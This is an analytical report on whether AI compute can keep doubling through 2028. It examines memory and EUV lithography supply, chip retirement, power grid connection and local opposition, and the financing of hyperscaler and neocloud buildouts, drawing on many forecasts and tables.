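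Weaker sales of phones and computers would add only a little to the supply of high-bandwidth memory. A one-quarter fall in shipments of consumer devices would free up ordinary memory equal to almost 80 percent of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits. But the same wafers would yield only a third to a quarter as many bits of high-bandwidth memory, or 20 to 27 percent of that demand. Memory makers also have less reason to switch than before, because ordinary memory has become about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory.

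AI companies will therefore probably have to pay more for memory in 2027. In March 2026 the founder of SemiAnalysis estimated that memory would account for 30 percent of the big technology companies' capital spending that year, according to Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026). Memory prices could explain part of the gap between spending and compute.

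### Lithography machines

Once the new cleanrooms are ready, TSMC has to fill them with machines. The most advanced ones print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML plans to raise its capacity for EUV machines and advanced machines of the older type by 30 percent in 2027. It had been considering another 30 percent for 2028 and is now looking for ways to exceed that. In October 2026, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers were asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

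A 30 percent rise in deliveries increases wafer output by less than 30 percent, because new machines join a large installed fleet. If one year's deliveries add 15 percent to the fleet and deliveries then rise by 30 percent a year, the fleet grows by 17 percent the next year and 19 percent the year after. Wafer output can grow somewhat faster than the fleet, because newer machines are faster and ASML sells upgrades for older ones.

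N3 wafers are the main limit in late 2026, with packaging and memory close behind. By 2028 the main limit will probably be lithography machines. The founder of SemiAnalysis already thought in March 2026 that the bottleneck was moving from packaging to EUV lithography. But the shortage depends on demand forecasts. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that inquiries about 2030 are not orders, and that customers can still change their forecasts before ASML delivers the machines.

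The wafer figures support the same conclusion as the packaging figures. In 2027, AI's larger share of N3 and a 1.35-fold gain in efficiency would together raise AI compute on that process 1.94-fold, so N3 output would have to grow by only 3 percent for that compute to double. This is somewhat too optimistic, because some of the N3 wafers replace 5-nanometer wafers that AI chips used before. In 2028, even if AI took all of N3, output would have to grow by about 27 percent for another doubling, unless AI also took many N2 wafers. Suppliers' plans therefore make a doubling of new compute plausible in 2027 but doubtful in 2028, and Dean's forecast slows at the same point.

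### What remains if spending stops growing

Physical limits on chip supply matter only while buyers want more chips than suppliers can make. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) worked out how fast compute would grow if spending stopped growing before supply reached those limits. Nesov compared the largest training systems from several different years.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost, including buildings |
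|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | Not given |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips (Stargate, Abilene) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, compute grows by a factor of about 160, or 3.55 times a year. From 2024 to 2026, the cost of a system grows 2.35 times a year, while the cost of one H100's worth of compute falls from about $45,000 to $22,000. Price-performance therefore improves by a factor of 1.42 a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.39. Multiplying the two rates gives compute growth of about 3.3 times a year, slightly below the four-year average of 3.55 because growth was faster between 2022 and 2024.

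If costs kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 system was barely plausible and that nobody would pay for the 2030 one unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending levels off at $140 billion, compute grows only through better price-performance, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22.6 years, until about 2050.

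The 2026 entry, 1.1 million H100-equivalents, is close to the roughly one million that Epoch AI expected the Abilene site to reach that autumn. The 2028 entry, 15 million, looks high for a single site. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's projections, should have a quarter of that at the start of 2028. To reach 15 million, a lab would probably have to link several sites or wait longer.

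In a reply under the post, a commenter projected a milder slowdown. The commenter was evidently Dean, since they called the growth rates from the *AI 2027* compute forecast "my model". They multiplied growth in chip output, chip efficiency and the lab's share of the world's chips, rather than growth in spending and price-performance. Until 2027 the two methods nearly agree, since 1.65 × 1.35 × 1.5 gives growth of about 3.3 times a year. After that, the commenter assumed the lab's share would stop growing, while output would grow about 1.3 times a year as fabs expand and efficiency would improve about 1.2 times a year. Compute would then grow 1.56 times a year, and the next 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years, until 2045.

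The two results differ mainly because Nesov held spending constant while the commenter let chip supply keep growing. If fabs make 30 percent more chips each year and buyers spend no more in total, chips have to become much cheaper. The commenter thought falling profit margins could account for part of the price drop. Nesov answered that margins were at most about 60 percent of the cost of a training system, so removing them entirely would be a one-time saving of only 2.8 years.

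Nesov then allowed for slow growth in spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Based on that precedent, Nesov assumed that the largest AI companies of 2050 would each spend $420 billion a year, three times $140 billion, and put two years' spending into one training system. That system would cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure, and the second 2,000-fold gain would come about five years sooner, in 2045. This is roughly equivalent to spending growing 1.1 times a year, which would raise annual compute growth from 1.4 times at constant spending to about 1.54 times. By the end of the exchange, the two sides roughly agreed.

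The 1.4 figure could still be too high. Another commenter pointed out that if spending on chips stops growing, chip designers' research budgets probably stop growing too, and efficiency gains could nearly disappear. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be worse in that case and treated the historical trend only as a starting point.

At these rates, new compute would grow by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4 over 2027 and 2028, compared with at least four if scaling continued. But Nesov's calculation applies after spending levels off, which hasn't happened yet.

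### Longer lead times

Spending could also slow because large projects take longer to finish. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a piece for Epoch AI that investors would not fund a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Instead, they would fund perhaps a tenfold increase and see what it earned before deciding on the next, with a longer wait for larger increases.

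| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

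The fab upgrade takes two years because a lithography machine takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the fab then has to install it and raise its yield. Across the table, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of lead time.

Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, which add up from one step to the next, it would have one around 2035. Growth from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035 averages 1.5 times a year in dollars. With price-performance improving 1.4 times a year, compute would still roughly double every year.

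The argument has several weak points, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a project before it earns anything. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Government support or automation could shorten projects further. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since each tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, according to one caveat, although the main estimate elsewhere is about a year. Finally, the argument applies to a lab's total compute, so a lab could still increase the compute in its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using more of its chips for training.

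OpenAI's spending has since grown much faster than 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI based that rate on compute spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. At the same rate, spending would have reached about $29 billion a year later, but OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, almost four times the mid-2025 figure. The comparison is rough because it uses a full year's commitment and a mid-year rate, and because chip rents rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Even if OpenAI paid the higher rents on all its compute, the volume would have roughly tripled. At threefold growth, the date for reaching a trillion dollars without any delay moves to about 2029.

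Some lead times have also turned out shorter than Epoch AI expected. In 2025 it cited a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data center, which was then planned to exceed 1.5 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, Hyperion will probably exceed 1.5 gigawatts by the start of 2028.

At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's spending is in the range where labs need very large data centers and upgraded fabs. Another tenfold increase would be the hardest step because it would require new fabs, which take four to five years. TSMC has already started building fabs that will open in 2027 and 2028, before any lab spends that much, so part of that wait has already passed. Any additional fabs would still take the full four to five years.

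### When old chips retire

Nesov's August 2026 *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) predicted a stronger slowdown from about 2032. Nesov argued that the supply of EUV machines and skilled labor would hold back growth in yearly chip production from about 2028. The stock of compute would still grow quickly for a few years, because companies would be adding far more chips than they retired. Around 2032, the many chips from the boom years would start to wear out or become obsolete, and more of each year's production would only replace them.

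A simple calculation shows how much retiring old chips affects growth in the world's stock of compute. Suppose the compute added each year grows 2.5-fold annually through 2027 and each chip lasts five years. The table shows how many times larger the stock becomes each year, depending on how fast additions grow from 2028 on.

| Yearly additions from 2028 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
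|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 1.56 times a year | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Grow 1.2 times a year | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Stay flat | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

In each case the growth rate falls most in 2028 and reaches its long-run level in 2032, when the chips from 2027 retire. Retirement hardly matters if annual additions keep growing by a factor of 1.56 each year, but if additions stay flat, it stops the stock from growing.

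Commenters on the post doubted that growth in chip supply would slow this much. One pointed to Nvidia's plans for a new chip architecture in 2028, along with newer packaging and memory and larger production volumes. Nesov replied that compute would keep growing, but more slowly than between 2022 and 2027. A commenter also argued that TSMC had run out of cleanroom space for 2026 and 2027 and would not repeat that mistake for 2028 and 2029. Nesov answered that EUV machines are a tighter limit than buildings. Transistors no longer shrink much, and each new process needs more EUV steps per wafer, so yearly production of compute might not grow much faster than the number of EUV machines.

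The same commenter expected Google's TPUs and Chinese chips to fill any gap Nvidia left. TPUs wouldn't help much if wafers are the limit, because they need the same N3 wafers as Nvidia's chips. Chinese fabs could add supply, but they would have to produce far more than they do now to make up for a worldwide slowdown.

Nesov's newer argument is more pessimistic than the one from 2025, which still had price-performance improving 1.4 times a year. If compute can grow only about as fast as the number of EUV machines, the 1.2 row is closer to Nesov's view than the 1.56 row. ASML's plans make the flat case unlikely for the next few years. Even constant deliveries would enlarge the fleet as long as they exceeded retirements, and ASML intends to increase deliveries. Whether yearly additions grow closer to 1.2 or 1.56 times depends largely on how much more computing chip designers can get from each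 wafer and whether ASML keeps expanding after 2028.

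## Can enough electric power be connected in time?

A new chip adds no working compute until a data center has the power to run it. Dean expected AI data centers to need 29 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Dean also expected companies to add 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, each needing 550 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. That would add 33 GW, for a total of 62 GW. About 50 GW of the total would be in the US, equal to about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. The leading lab would use about 10 GW.

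Dean's forecast started too low, at 15 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by then need about 30 GW. It multiplies the number of chips by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else in the building. The 30 GW is the capacity needed to run all the chips at full load at once, so actual consumption is lower. Chip sales were only slightly above Dean's forecast, so most of the gap comes from power per chip, which works out to about 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent for Epoch AI and about 830 for Dean.

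Dean's figures fit newer chips better. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that the computing hardware at Meta's Hyperion will need 1,632 megawatts. That is about 440 watts for each of its 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or 530 to 620 watts with Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling. Colossus 2, which has older chips, needs about 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent on the same basis.

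A better estimate of the requirement therefore starts from 30 GW and adds the power for Dean's new chips in 2026 and 2027. The result is about 80 GW by the end of 2027, or 93 GW if the chips from 2026 use as much power as those in Colossus 2. With Dean's split between countries, the US would need 65 to 75 GW of that. For new compute to double again in 2028, roughly another 47 GW would be needed worldwide. That figure already assumes that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient, the recent yearly rate according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

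The leading labs plan to grow at least this fast. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI would pass Dean's 10 GW for the leading lab. It would have to find the power in many places, because its Stargate program is due to exceed 9 GW only by 2029, and the hardware at the five largest sites Epoch AI tracks, which serve several companies, will need about 9 GW in total once the sites are complete.

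### Connection takes longer than construction

The US has about 1,280 GW of generating capacity, so even 75 GW for AI would be only about 6 percent of the total. But electricity demand grew by less than 1 percent a year for two decades, as Anthropic pointed out in 2025, so utilities had little reason to build quickly. A grid also has to meet demand in its busiest hour and deliver power to the particular site where it will be used.

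A gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less to build (Epoch AI, 2025), but a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (International Energy Agency [IEA], 2026). Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the data center, take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take around five. Before connecting a large project, the grid operator studies whether the local network can carry the load and which lines or substations need upgrades. New power plants go through the same process, so a long queue of data centers can also delay the plants that would supply them.

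The queue in Texas shows how badly the process is strained. By December 2024, large customers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for about 63 GW, roughly three quarters of it for data centers. By January 2026 the requests exceeded 230 GW, while the state's record demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of these projects. Rystad Energy's *The $750 billion buildout* (2026) forecasts that less than half of the 262 GW of data centers that companies have announced will be built. But ERCOT can't tell in advance which projects will go ahead, and speculative requests hold up serious ones. Some grid operators now ask for larger deposits, or connect whichever project is ready first.

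### Ways around the queue

Developers can afford expensive alternatives because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data center, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years, that is $8,000 to $10,000 a year. Running a kilowatt all year costs about $1,750 at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, near the top of the range for average US prices since 2000. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly total by less than a fifth. Leaving finished hardware idle for a year would waste several times as much as that increase.

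The quickest way to avoid the queue has been to burn gas next to the data center. xAI did this to get its first Colossus data center, then a 140-megawatt site, running within months (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants beside their biggest sites, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. The IEA calculates that developers of a site without a grid connection must install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses, to cover generator breakdowns and sudden changes in load.

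On-site gas power is also getting slower to build as more companies try it. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and with a five-year lead time, a turbine ordered that year arrives in about 2030. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the planned US projects. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that on-site gas will supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the US, but expresses doubt that it is faster than connecting to the grid at large scale.

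**Flexible demand** could free up far more power. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent at the right times. That equals switching them off completely for 22 hours a year, so little compute would be lost. A grid operator can offer to connect a data center sooner in exchange for the right to cut its supply during shortages. This is technically difficult because large training runs need steady power and data center operators have little practice at interrupting them. Google has gone furthest with this approach and hired Tyler Norris, the Duke University researcher whose paper started the debate.

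Batteries make such arrangements easier. The load of an AI data center can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and batteries absorb the swings. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. But batteries run down after a few hours, so they can power a site through a peak in demand but can't replace a power plant.

A lab can also spread its work over several sites, each with a smaller connection. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, which would need fast fiber-optic links between them. It expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. On current trends, the largest training runs could need 10 GW around 2030. Developers may then have to link sites, because the largest US power plant has a capacity of only about 7 GW.

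Small nuclear reactors will come too late to matter by 2028. Data-center companies had agreements for 45 GW of them at the end of 2025, but the IEA expects the first to start operating around 2030.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Published forecasts are hard to compare because some cover only AI while others cover all data centers, and some give peak capacity while others give energy used over a year. The 451 Research figures are from Quartz (2026), and the Gartner figures are from Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) and ICTbusiness' *Data Center Electricity Consumption Set to Grow 26 Percent in 2026*. The table converts the IEA's yearly consumption figures into an average load.

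| Forecaster | What it covers | 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | AI, US | Not given | At least 50 GW by 2028 |
| Ostrovsky (July 2026) | AI, US | Not given | Up to 100 GW in 2030 |
| 451 Research | All data centers, grid power only, US | 62 GW | 134 GW in 2030 |
| Gartner | All data centers, world | 104 GW | 290 GW in 2030 |
| IEA | All data centers, world, average load | 55 GW | 108 GW in 2030 |
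| IEA | AI-focused data centers, world, average load | About 17 GW | 53 GW in 2030 |

The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the US power industry, expects data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity in 2030, according to Quartz. That range is 60 percent higher than in its 2024 report.

Most of these forecasts are too low for compute to keep growing at its recent pace. If new compute doubled in 2028, AI in the US would need over 100 GW by the end of that year, about two years before Ostrovsky's trend reaches that level. 451 Research forecasts about 59 GW of additional grid power for data centers of every kind between 2026 and 2030. Gartner forecasts an additional 40 GW or so a year worldwide, which is closer to the 33 GW new AI chips would need in 2027 and the 47 GW in 2028.

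A low forecast doesn't prove that power is scarce, though. The IEA derives electricity demand from expected server shipments, and AI uses less power in its central case largely because AI chip shipments grow only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. As Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also works from equipment shipments. The Electric Power Research Institute starts from existing and announced construction projects and assumes that some share gets built, so its range depends on how many announcements are serious.

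Construction is a more reliable guide. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), from the research firm BloombergNEF, counts more than 23 GW of data-center capacity under construction worldwide. That figure covers only computing hardware, and with cooling the sites would need about 28 to 32 GW. Even if AI used all of this capacity, it would meet slightly less than the power needs of the new chips of 2027.

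In 2024 Epoch AI's study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that power would probably be the first limit on training runs, followed by chip manufacturing. So far chip manufacturing has been the first limit instead. The power capacity of AI data centers has grown quickly, while there are shortages at nearly every stage of chip production. By December 2025 Epoch AI was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* similarly argues that a hypothetical national project would run short of chips well before it ran short of power.

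The 2024 study's ranking could still prove right, because it looked ahead to 2030 and Gartner still calls power a binding constraint. The study's assumption that a single company could obtain 10 to 40 percent of the available supply already looks reasonable. OpenAI's 1.9 GW was about 6 percent of the total at the end of 2025, and 12 GW at the end of 2027 would be 13 to 15 percent.

### Local opposition

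On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, across 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills is mixed. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in a 2025 study that states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower average prices, since more customers share the fixed cost of the grid. States with many data centers, such as Virginia, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed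 up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some industry observers blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts instead. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

Air pollution is easier to trace. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed its gas turbines. Such turbines are the quickest way around the grid queue, but they are therefore also one of the most likely to provoke opposition.

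Opposition had begun to stop projects well before the vote. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 US projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. At the IEA's capital cost per kilowatt, those projects total 2 to 2.5 GW, or more if the $98 billion excludes chips. A year at that rate would affect 8 to 10 GW, which is large compared with the roughly 27 GW that AI would have to add in the US in 2027. But some of those projects will only start late or move elsewhere, and at least 37 states were still offering data centers tax incentives in late 2025.

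Grid operators and governments can also impose limits directly. In Alberta, Canada, data center developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since reopened applications for just 0.2 GW.

The November 2026 votes will probably have little effect on compute before 2028. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so the largest sites it lists as due by then are already being built. New restrictions mainly affect projects that would open in 2028 or later.

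### Plentiful power, few chips: China

IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand will grow 5.5 percent in China in 2026, compared with close to 2 percent in the US. China uses about a third of the world's electricity, so a year of growth at that rate adds about as much demand as all the world's data centers consume in a year.

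Yet Chinese companies had only about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures in the newsletter post *Weekly*. That was about 6 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Cheap power makes that inefficiency less expensive but doesn't increase the supply of chips. The IEA reports that senior Chinese officials have warned against building too many data centers, and that developers have recently cancelled many projects.

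### How much compute a power shortage would cost

If 10 of the 33 GW for 2027's new chips arrived a year late, about 18 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents in Dean's forecast would sit idle, at 550 watts each. Because the forecast has the stock growing 2.25-fold a year, the world would reach any given level of working compute only about three months later than it otherwise would. A single lab could lose more time if the delay hit its main site, but it could rent capacity elsewhere at a higher price.

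A lasting limit on new connections would matter more. If the power added each year stopped growing after 2027, the compute added each year could grow only as fast as chips became more energy-efficient, about 1.4 times a year. To double new compute in 2028, utilities and developers would have to connect over 40 percent more power that year than in 2027. Much of the equipment for 2028 must already be on order, and most turbines ordered in the 2025 surge will arrive after 2028.

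A shortage of power is therefore unlikely to stop the growth of compute by 2028. Through 2027, while chips are scarcer than power, it will mostly raise costs, delay some sites and push others to places with spare capacity. In 2028 it could keep the amount of new compute from doubling, even if chip factories produced more than planned.

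## Can the buildout be financed through 2028?

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for the buildout from their operating cash flow, the money a business brings in after running costs. Capex took about 60 percent of that money at the five largest hyperscalers in 2025 and will take nearly all of it in 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence*. The group's free cash flow, what remains after capex, is turning negative for the first time. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that free cash flow has already turned negative at Alphabet and Meta.

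Further growth therefore depends on outside money or much higher sales. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending on chips has to grow by 43 percent a year for new compute to double annually. If it buys only 1.2 times as much, as the figures for the first half of 2026 suggest, spending has to grow by 67 percent.

### Where the money comes from

Cash flow is still the largest source of funding for the buildout. The rating agency Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026 (Song, 2026, *Moody's Warns Six US AI Companies Will Spend Over $1 Trillion in 2027*). They generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, about $156 billion less than that. The bank JPMorgan forecast in June that hyperscaler capex would pass $1.1 trillion in 2027 and operating cash flow would pass $900 billion, leaving a gap of roughly $200 billion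 even before dividends (Fortune, 2026).

Bonds fill much of the gap. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will sell over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount (Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe.

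Investors have started to ask for better terms. About 60 percent of the bonds the five companies sold in 2026 have lost money, with an average return of minus 1.8 percent, according to CFi's *AI Giants to Issue Far Fewer US Bonds in 2027* (2026), a Chinese report. The extra interest investors demand over government bonds rose by an average of 0.23 percentage points. In early December Amazon instead raised $13 billion with convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares.

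Leases keep much of the borrowing off the hyperscalers' books. A developer builds a data center, a hyperscaler promises to rent it for many years, and the developer borrows against that promise. The lender may be a bank or a private credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies. Moody's counts $2.8 trillion of commitments at the five hyperscalers in mid-2026. Most of that is outside its measure of their debt, which was about $770 billion. About $1 trillion of the commitments are data-center leases that have not started yet. The total was $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026).

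The Bank of England puts combined debt and commitments at just over $4 trillion, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Moody's figures add up to about $3.6 trillion. The Bank's count includes SpaceX, which probably explains part of the difference. These obligations are not losses, and they overlap with future capex because they include equipment orders. They also make it hard for a hyperscaler to cut spending quickly, which gives the buildout some protection in 2027.

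Even these counts may be incomplete. S&P Global, another rating agency, thinks the largest technology companies have more AI-linked liabilities than are now known, although its top analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). One reason is that financing for data centers and smaller AI companies may create obligations that S&P does not capture (EconoTimes, 2026, *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure*).

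**Chip-backed loans** matter most to neoclouds, which have less cash and lower credit ratings. The lender can take the borrower's chips if the borrower stops paying. Because chips lose value within a few years, these loans have to be repaid much sooner than a loan on a building. JPMorgan expects such lending to be the next stage of AI finance, according to Zhitong Finance's *JPMorgan: AI Capital Spending Keeps Expanding* (2026).

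Some neoclouds also borrow for very short periods. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes a 364-day loan that Nebius, a neocloud, took from Citi while investors in riskier bonds were waiting for the US midterm elections. Nebius will have to replace that loan on whatever terms lenders offer when it comes due.

Cailian Press's *AI Capital Spending Boom Nearing Its End?* (2026) reports a November 2026 forecast by JPMorgan strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum. They expect AI companies to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027, $65 billion from riskier bonds and loans, and $25 billion to $35 billion from securities backed by pools of loans or rents. Together, these would cover about 39 percent of the $1.4 trillion the strategists expect the industry to spend. Company cash and private lending would have to supply most of the rest.

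For 2027 through 2031, they expect the industry to add 151 GW of data centers for $7 trillion, or about $46 billion per gigawatt, in line with the IEA's cost estimates. Of this, $2.9 trillion has to be equity, mostly the companies' own cash, because the bond market is near its limit. If borrowing covers the other $4.1 trillion, that matches the debt JPMorgan expected in June, when it forecast $5.5 trillion of spending through 2030 (Fortune). The periods differ by a year, but the later forecast adds $1.5 trillion of spending and no debt.

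Other banks expect the technology giants to borrow less in the bond market in 2027. Citi forecasts a drop of more than 10 percent in their dollar borrowing, Barclays a drop of 12.3 percent, and Bank of America a drop of almost 20 percent once loans and short-term debt are included. JPMorgan's forecast of $450 billion, up from $368 billion in 2026, probably covers a wider group of borrowers. If the lower forecasts are right, either other kinds of financing will have to grow faster or spending will have to grow more slowly.

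### One dollar in a circular deal

Suppliers also invest in their own customers. Nvidia put $2 billion into CoreWeave in early 2026, according to CFi's *Neocloud Stocks Fall as AI Spending Forecasts Drop* (2026), and CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips. A simplified version of such a deal, with invented proportions, goes like this:

1. Nvidia pays a neocloud $1 for new shares.
2. The neocloud uses that dollar as a cushion to borrow $3, pledging the chips it is about to buy.
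3. It buys $4 of chips from Nvidia. If half the price is profit, Nvidia earns $2.
4. An AI lab rents the chips. It pays partly from sales to its customers and partly from money its investors have put in.

The dollar has returned to Nvidia as part of a $4 sale. The chips are real, and if the lab's customers pay enough, everyone in the chain makes money.

If the lab can't raise more money and stops paying rent, the neocloud can't repay its $3 loan, so the lenders take the chips. If the chips now sell for $2, the lenders lose $1 and Nvidia's $1 of shares in the neocloud is worthless. Nvidia has still made $1 on the deal, but it won't get the next $4 order, and the used chips compete with its new ones. Lenders also become more careful with other neoclouds, including those whose customers pay on time.

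The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is more likely to spread to another. It found that market swings had so far spread only to a limited extent.

Nvidia's stake is small next to CoreWeave's $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue. The trading firm Jane Street, which doesn't sell AI chips, invested twice as much during 2026 ($1 billion in April and $3 billion in December). The danger of a circular deal depends mainly on how the lab pays its rent, because a lab that pays from customer revenue can keep paying when investors lose interest.

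### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasters expect another year of fast growth and then an abrupt slowdown. The table gives total or AI-related capex, depending on the forecaster. Huanqiu's *Countdown for the Computing Boom* (2026), a Chinese report from late November, gives the figures from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Capital Economics and the London research firm Entext. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives those from the market research firm TrendForce, and EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) gives those from S&P. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) gives the consensus of analysts, and SunMedia's *Neocloud Spending Forecast Cut by Nearly 40 Percent* (2026) gives the Bloomberg Intelligence forecast.

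| Forecaster | Date | Who or what it covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | June 2026 | Hyperscalers | $650 billion | Over $1.1 trillion | Not given |
| Analyst consensus | August 2026 | Hyperscalers | $791 billion | Over $1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion (up 60%) | Not given |
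| JPMorgan | November 2026 | All AI-related capex | A little over half of 2027 | $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth near zero from early 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | By November 2026 | AI hyperscalers | $800 billion (implied) | $1.2 trillion (up 50%) | Not given |
| Entext | By November 2026 | AI hyperscalers | Not given | Up about 25% | Not given |
| Morgan Stanley | By November 2026 | Cloud companies | Not given | Not given | Up 12% |
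| Capital Economics | By November 2026 | AI investment | Not given | Not given | Down about 10% |
| Moody's | December 2026 | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | $800 billion | Over $1 trillion | Not given |
| S&P | December 2026 | Six largest hyperscalers | Not given | Over $1.4 trillion | Not given |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | December 2026 | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Not given | Up about 40% | Up by a high single-digit percentage |

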